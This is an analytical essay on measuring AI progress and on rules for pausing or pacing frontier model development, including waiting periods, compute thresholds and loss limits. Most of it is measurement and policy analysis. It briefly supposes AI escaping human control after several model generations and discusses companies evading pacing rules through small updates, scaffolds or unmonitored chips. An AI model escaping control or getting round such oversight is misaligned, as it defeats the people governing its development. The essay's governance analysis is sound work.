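The formula uses one number to describe a model's ability, which hides differences that matter for automated research. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A forecaster interested in AI that builds AI would probably care more about the software score, even though Astra leads overall.

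An index score also depends on which benchmarks it includes. On Anthropic's version of the index, which includes internal tests, Fable 5.1 scores 4.7 points higher than Fable 5. On Epoch AI's version, the difference is about 1.5 points, but Epoch AI refits its index as results arrive, so the two models' scores may come from different fits. A benchmark can also overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the automatic tests.

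### Why loss broke its trend and the indexes did not

If base models matter as much as Pachocki thinks, a sudden improvement in them should have shown up in the indexes. In a note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why no such improvement appeared. Both the ECI and the MCI let models write at length, so better use of tokens can raise a score, as a better base model can. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, the balance between base model quality and token use has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

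Suppose OpenAI's index score rose by 15 points in 2025, 2 from better base models and 13 from better use of tokens. If pretraining then sped up fourfold, base models would contribute 8 points a year, and the total would stay at 15 only if the contribution from token use fell to 7. With a sevenfold speed-up, that contribution would have to fall to 1.

The explanation therefore requires gains in token use to have slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. This timing may be only partly a coincidence. The first models trained to reason probably made the easiest gains in token use, and a company that moves chips and staff to pretraining has fewer left for reinforcement learning. METR also gives a range of about four to ten for the change in the loss trend, depending on the fit, and the coincidence is smaller at the low end.

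A test with a small, fixed limit on output tokens could check the hypothesis. Models could no longer raise their scores by thinking for longer, so if the hypothesis is right, the trend in their scores should bend in early 2026, roughly as loss did. If it did not, the more likely explanation would be that loss on OpenAI's code overstates how much its base models improved.

### The time horizon and its missing tasks

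METR's time horizon has units that anyone can understand. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve in which the chance that an agent succeeds falls as human time *t* rises:

*P* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

At *t* = *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can run. An agent with a horizon of 16 hours might finish a 16-hour task in one hour, or fail at it after 30 hours.

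METR first estimated, in 2025, that the horizon doubled about every seven months. By early 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In April, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Anthropic, METR described this as "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* likewise describes the older set of tasks as mostly saturated at the 50% level. If the horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months since April, it would now be about 75 hours, but nobody has enough tasks of that length to check.

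Longer tasks are slow and expensive to produce. Having three people attempt each of twenty 100-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one person. A team of ten would need perhaps four months, by which time the horizon might have doubled again. Estimating how long a task would take is cheaper than having people attempt it, but it adds error where the measure is already weakest.

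Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated time horizon more than its doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to account for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when failed attempts were counted, and a consistent error as large as the difference between individual people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

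The fitted curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Any fast growth in the horizon between 2 and 30 minutes was partly due to the tasks themselves.

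*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that the steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the shape of the curve, since one can calculate much the same horizons from a model's overall accuracy and the lengths of the tasks. This shows that the horizon is largely a benchmark score in different units. But it doesn't explain the speed of the trend, because the shape of the curve doesn't determine whether the next model will solve more tasks, or whether it will do so within four months.

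### Scales with no fixed intervals

The objection to the time horizon also applies to capabilities indexes. Nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on such an index represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 150 to 160. The distances between scores depend on the function σ, and other functions can fit the benchmark results about as well. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the data would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

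The order of the scores is enough to decide which model is better, but measuring acceleration also requires knowing how much progress each point represents. Suppose that each index point represents 3% more progress than the point below it. A steady gain of 15 points a year would then mean that progress speeds up by 56% every year. If each point instead represents 3% less than the one below it, the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic disappears, because the later points represent less than half as much progress on average as the earlier ones. The choice of scale also matters for time horizons. The step from 8 hours to 16 is the same size as the step from 4 to 8 on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale it is as large as all the progress up to 8 hours.

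Some claims about progress do not depend on the scale used to measure it. If a trend bends sharply on one date, the ratio of the slopes just before and just after that date is the same on every smooth scale, because changing the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor. A factor-of-two change in slope within a month of a break is therefore more trustworthy than one between the averages of two long periods. Forecasts of when a model will match a given result also need only a trend that has been regular on some scale, whatever that scale means.

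The most robust comparison is between the times needed to make the same improvement with and without AI. If a company takes six months to get from one model to a better one with AI, and would have taken twelve without it, AI has made the company twice as fast between those two models, whatever scale is used to measure progress. A comparison of the present pace with the pace of 2024 can depend on the scale, because the two periods cover different parts of it.

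### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

A speed-up factor is the pace of progress with AI's help divided by the pace without it. The pace without AI can mean the company's pace now if it stopped using AI, or its actual pace before AI was useful. The first avoids the problem of intervals, but nobody can observe it. The second can be observed, but a speed-up measured against it also includes the effects of hiring, chips and luck.

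Published speedup factors are also for different things. At Anthropic, AI made a small training program run 52 times as fast, staff said it made them about twelve times as fast, and METR estimates that the company's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before. *My picture of the present in AI* describes a similar gap at an earlier stage, when agents made engineering about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less because engineering is only part of the work, research also needs compute for experiments, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

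Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, asking how much faster AI must have made researchers if it has made capabilities improve twice as fast.

Cotra starts from the premise that capability grows with effective compute. METR measured an index, so a doubled pace on the index has to mean that effective compute is growing twice as fast. Cotra then assumes that training compute has kept growing at its old rate and that better algorithms supply all the extra progress. If algorithms used to account for a share *s* of the growth, they must now improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. This is 2.5 when *s* is two thirds and 3 when *s* is one half, so Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

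Researchers need chips as well as time to find better algorithms. Cotra uses a formula like Greenblatt's, but with an exponent of 0.5 on both research labour and compute for experiments. If AI has not changed the supply of compute, doubling the pace requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times, which gives the range of 4 to 9.

The exponent matters a great deal, so the rows below use Greenblatt's 0.55, Cotra's 0.5, and Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.3 for adding researchers who work in parallel.

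| Exponent on labour | Algorithms twice as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

The last figure nearly matches Anthropic's April estimate that doubling its pace would take about a fortyfold gain in productivity. Part of the disagreement may be over what a gain in labour means. Cotra means researchers who do everything ten times faster, which is worth much more than ten times as many researchers, because a larger team duplicates work and has to coordinate.

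Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to grow faster to hold the new pace. Suppose staff used to grow by half each year and experiment compute doubled, so their product tripled. Three months at 2.5 times the old pace use up seven and a half months' worth of ideas, four and a half more than usual. In those extra months the product would normally have grown by a factor of 1.5, and AI now has to supply that growth through labour alone. The required speed-up rises from 6.3 to about 9.4, close to Cotra's rough figure of 10.

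The same calculation for a full year gives a required speed-up of about 32. If ideas get harder to find this quickly, steady progress at twice the old pace is already evidence that AI's help is growing fast. This is the more surprising part of Cotra's argument, and it assumes that ordinary growth in staff and chips was previously only just enough to keep progress steady.

Cotra notes that a figure of 10 is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report. This is weak support, because those reports are loose and another exponent could easily have produced 5 or 40. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a much lower bound. If Anthropic also bought extra chips for experiments, as Tadepalli thinks, the required speed-up is smaller. Twice the usual compute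 would cut it from 6.3 to about 3.1.

### Readings from a model that changes every night

All five measures can in principle track a model that a company updates every night, but some can detect far smaller changes than others. The table assumes recent rates of progress.

| Measure | Change in one day | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | about 0.3% from better algorithms | Estimating *A* takes months of comparisons with older methods |
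| Pretraining loss | about 0.0004 | A post-trained model no longer predicts raw text as its base model did |
| Capabilities index | about 0.04 points | The uncertainty for a single model is about 3 points either way |
| Time horizon | about 0.6% | Too few long tasks, and a possible error of a factor of 2.3 |
| Speed-up factor | none if the pace is steady | Months of scores from another measure |

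Loss is by far the most sensitive measure. If the models from two nights typically differ by 0.1 in their loss on a single token, a million independent tokens are enough to measure the average difference to within about 0.0001. Real tokens are not independent, so the company would need more text, but processing text takes little compute. Keeping the test text out of the training data is difficult when the model learns from the company's own work every day.

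The index and the horizon are better measured on a copy of the model saved every few months. At 15 points a year, the index takes more than two months to move by 3 points. This is no worse than the present situation, in which companies release a model every month or two, but daily updates would not improve it. Running the same benchmarks every night would also make developers more likely to train for them, intentionally or not.

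The speed-up factor would be affected least if separate models disappeared, because it measures the pace of progress rather than the level reached. But that pace is calculated from changes in the index or the loss, so an error in either carries over into the factor. The factor also needs a baseline, and estimates of what researchers would have achieved without AI will become less reliable as fewer of them remember how to work without it.

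### How forecasts combine the measures

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a forecasting model in December 2025 that combines several of these measures. It uses effective compute to represent capability, and METR's time horizon to help estimate how much effective compute AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. Coding work by people and AI combines with compute to determine how many experiments the company can run, and "research taste" determines how much it learns from each one. What it learns makes its algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute. This makes the AI better at coding and research taste, and the loop repeats. The forecasting model calculates the speed-up factor at each point in time.

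If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, mismeasuring it by a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any milestone by only a little over four months. The date depends more on how long a horizon AI needs. Starting from 75 hours, AI would reach a horizon of one working month in about four months and one working year in about seventeen.

In February 2026, Kwa used a version of the AI Futures model reduced to eight parameters to project that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Davidson calls METR's later findings at Anthropic a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, and Cotra thinks a naive reading of them implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, have projected.

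*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) uses the capabilities index in place of effective compute and divides the feedback loop into three links. A higher index score provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises the index. Suppose a 15-point gain quadruples research labour, but a shortage of compute means that total effort only doubles. If the next 15 points require 1.5 times as much effort as the last 15, they take three quarters as long. If they require three times as much, they take 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. The pace stays constant if the required effort also doubles, which corresponds to a reproduction number of 1.

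Davidson thinks the link from index score to labour is much stronger than he used to, because labour seems to have grown very quickly while scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He has changed his mind less about the other two links. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. Compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, though. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has to explain it by a stronger link from effort to index score, or by faster growth in hiring or experiment compute. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but leaves the question open.

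None of these models requires a count of generations, but separate AI models still affect the calculations, partly because an improvement takes time to affect research. In Davidson's loop, a higher score provides more labour only once staff can use the better AI model, so training and testing time matter even if nobody numbers the resulting models.

The other is the data, because every point on a chart of index scores or time horizons is a model with a date that a company chose. Suppose a company's models improve by a steady 15 points a year, and over one year it cuts the time between finishing a model and releasing it from six months to three. The models released that year will span fifteen months of research, and their scores will rise by almost 19 points. On a chart of release dates, progress will seem to have sped up by a quarter. METR avoided part of this problem at Anthropic by using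 internal access dates, but outside forecasters usually have only the release date.

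## Rules that must say when a new model begins

A regulator who requires tests before a new model goes into use has to define when a new model begins, because someone at the company has to know on a given day whether a system needs testing. A forecaster can do without that definition and draw a model that changes every night as a line on a chart. Tax law has a similar need for a cut-off date, since a shop's owner can't file accounts without one, even though nothing happens to the business at midnight on 31 December. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects policymakers to adopt a flawed way of slowing AI down if nobody has worked out a usable one first.

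A rule could draw the line at a more capable model, an amount of training compute, a measured level of ability, or the pace of a whole company's progress. Two hypothetical developers would be hard cases for such a rule. One makes fifty small updates to its model over a year, each worth 0.4 points on a capabilities index, for a total of 20 points. The other leaves the weights unchanged and improves only the scaffold. Scaffold changes can also produce large gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a programming test from 19.0% to 59.5%.

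### A wait for each stronger model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could later lengthen. During that time, a company could not use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants a principled way to distinguish routine uses of AI in development, which go back years, from AI that builds its own successor without human involvement.

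How many models would have to wait depends on the size of the margin and on which earlier model is used for comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 each scored just under 5 points more than its predecessor on Anthropic's internal index, so both would have to wait under a 3-point margin but not under a 5-point one. The choice of index also matters, because Fable 5.1's gain was only about 1.5 points on Epoch AI's version. Lifland (2026) modelled the proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and assumed that it covered every incremental improvement, which he called a generous assumption.

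Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes its terms, which cover "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Read literally, this sets no minimum improvement, so even a 0.4-point update would have to wait if the model was already the most capable one.

If the rule uses a margin and the regulator compares each update with the one before it, the developer of the fifty updates never has to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. If the margin is 5 points, the thirteenth update crosses it. From then on, the rule covers the whole model family. The developer files each checkpoint's hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) with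 an auditor, and for a set number of days may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. With a 60-day wait, the company's agents would run on a version about eight updates old, or 3.3 points behind the newest. A regulator would still have to define a family, most obviously as the models that share a pretraining run.

SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December, would start the clock when the model's weights last changed, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start it only when the model is released to the public, according to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it shouldn't trust it to build the next one.

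| Proposal | What has to wait | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Each model that advances the frontier | End of training |
| annawang | Every checkpoint in a covered family | The developer files a hash |
| SB 27 | Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The last change to the weights |
| Patel | Each new model | Public release |

Under SB 27's rule, a model that changes every week could still do research, because the developer could save a copy each week and use the copies that were old enough. Patel's rule has a stronger effect on the fifty updates, because the waiting period never starts for a version that the company keeps to itself.

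Under all of these rules, the waits for different models overlap because training continues while each version waits, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits. Häggström, who thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate, adds the waits together. He supposes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of Claude and multiplies six by 14 to get 84 days of extra time. The same calculation for fifty updates gives 700 days, nearly two years, for what may be the same progress in smaller pieces. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, instead used the AI Futures Project's model of continuous progress. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one waiting.

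A waiting period lengthens Burtsev's generation interval but does not change the reproduction number, so it slows a self-sustaining loop without stopping it. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the interval is six months, adding 60 days cuts the effect's maximum growth from 2.25-fold to about 1.84-fold a year.

A developer that improves only its scaffold avoids any wait tied to the weights. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two kinds of lag. One requires research agents to run on models that are at least a certain number of months old, and the other requires the agents to be no more capable than the AI the company had trained by that many months ago. A year-old model in a new scaffold passes the age test but could fail the capability test. The age test is much easier to enforce, because an auditor needs only a hash and a date. The capability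 test is harder because sixty days of progress at 20 points a year is 3.3 points, about the same as the uncertainty in a single model's score.

Amodei's defenders could reply that scaffold gains are less dangerous, because people have had time to study the underlying model, and that such gains eventually run out. They would be partly right, since Ao Qu's research agents got stuck on longer tasks until his team trained the model as well. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain seems too large to leave outside a rule about significantly greater capabilities. Starting a 60-day clock at every edit to an agent's instructions would also be a mistake, because it would freeze tools that engineers change several times a day.

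### Lines drawn in compute

Laws on frontier AI have mostly set their thresholds by training compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A company can estimate a run's compute before starting it, and an auditor can check the figure against records of chip use. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below 10²⁶.

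To apply the EU AI Act, the European Commission had to decide which models the law covers and when a modified model becomes a new one. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a general-purpose model begins with its large pretraining run, and any later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model. As a rule of thumb, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

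For the original developer, this defines a generation by its base model, so neither fifty updates nor any amount of work on the scaffold produces a new model. For a different company, the result depends on whether the Commission counts updates together or separately. If each of fifty updates uses 1% of the original compute, their total is half of the original compute, which is over the threshold, but each update alone is far below it.

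The Commission could reply that its definition settles who is responsible for a model, and that testing is a separate matter. A hospital that tunes a model on its own records shouldn't take on all the duties of the company that built it, and that company shouldn't be able to escape its duties by renaming the model. The company's duties last for the model's whole life, and companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to keep assessing the model's risks for that long. This is a good answer for the fifty updates, provided the reassessments are frequent enough.

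Scaffolds are a harder case. Before the guidelines appeared, Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's AI Act regulates "models", while more of the risk may come from the systems and agents that developers build around them. He also doubted that the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute could cover gains from reasoning without being "stretched quite far".

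Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, avoided both problems by combining a compute threshold with a fixed schedule. The company had to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If each of the fifty updates raised effective compute by 3%, the forty-seventh would bring the total increase past fourfold. The schedule would have required a test long before that, and it would also have caught the new scaffold. Because effective compute is hard to estimate, the schedule was probably the more dependable trigger.

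A 2024 revision defined a model as "notably more capable" if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and other work to draw out its capabilities. A legislator who wanted to make "significantly greater" precise could start from this definition.

A compute threshold can also weaken a rule that doesn't otherwise depend on compute. SB 27's waiting period covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, worry that companies will do their research with smaller models instead. They think a new model below the threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, it would take about two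 years before 10²⁵ operations could achieve what 10²⁶ do now. The worry is therefore justified only if algorithms are now improving much faster than that, or if current frontier models are only slightly above the threshold. Both are plausible, given how low Anthropic's figures are.

### A fixed level of ability

Pachocki's common limits don't require anyone to define a new model. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, which calls for a measure that works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". Developers would agree not to go past a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The industry would then agree on the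 next limit.

A developer can't evade a rule based on a fixed level by improving its model in small steps. If a company started from OpenAI's best unreleased model, which has a loss of 0.732, and each update lowered the loss by 0.001, the thirty-third update would take it below 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities.

But this works only if the updates improve the base model. If all fifty are post-training, the loss may not change, as happened between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. A new scaffold doesn't change the loss either. Of the measures Kaplan would add, overall capability would catch both developers, as long as evaluators test the model inside the scaffold the company's own staff use and repeat the test as the scaffold changes.

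Pachocki's proposal leaves room for such measures. A loss limit also has the advantage of applying early, before the company has spent months on post-training, whereas a capability test comes after the capability exists. That is a reason to keep loss as one limit among several. The limit would have to allow for differences between tokenizers because, as Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would look closer to the limit.

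Successive limits would create something like generations again. All development between one limit and the next would form a single stage, however many models or updates it included, and each stage would end when people learned to monitor AI better.

### The company as the unit

Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is a doubled pace with AI as a plausible cause. It applies to the company, not to any one model. METR's autumn assessment also examined the whole company, and left open whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Splitting progress into smaller updates doesn't change a company's pace. A better scaffold also counts toward that pace if it raises scores or speeds up research.

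The condition about AI is harder to apply. A rule that required AI alone to double the pace would need an overall pace 2.25 times the old one if AI accounts for 80% of the increase (METR's estimate), and almost 3.2 times if it accounts for 46% (the figure in Tadepalli's worked example). Anthropic's wording sensibly avoids this calculation by requiring only that AI be a plausible cause.

A speed threshold also doesn't limit how capable systems can become. The developer of the fifty updates gains 20 points in a year, about 1.3 times Anthropic's old pace of 15, so it could continue indefinitely without crossing the threshold. A company at a steady 1.9 times would gain 57 points in two years, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, and wouldn't cross it either. Defenders could say that the threshold exists to detect a runaway loop, which is a matter of speed, and that other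 rules should deal with dangerous levels of ability, but this means the threshold isn't enough by itself. Measuring a pace also takes months of data, and even a clear result doesn't identify which system to test.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests a rule that doesn't count models and instead limits how much compute a company puts into capabilities research. The company would log all its computing work, classify it by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's example, a limit cuts the share of compute that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20%. Anthropic's September post on the pace of development already includes compute allocation as one of three company-wide measures. The other two are AI's share of the research and how well people oversee its agents.

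Under such a cap, the fifty updates and the scaffold experiments would draw on the same budget. But work on scaffolds may need little compute, so a developer could still make a lot of progress that way. Dean and Larsen's defenders could reply that the agents doing this work also run on chips, and that their running time counts as capabilities research. Counting it would limit how many agents work on the scaffold, but not how much they gain from each experiment.

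SB 27 includes a cap of this kind alongside its waiting period. Even the cap depends on a definition of a model, because it applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill does not yet set the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

A rule about single models also needs company-wide records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a regulator can't verify a delay on internal use without knowing what all of the company's chips are doing, because the company could run the delayed model on unmonitored chips. An auditor could tell from a hash and a filing date which version has to wait and until when, but would have to check the compute logs to find out whether the company waited.
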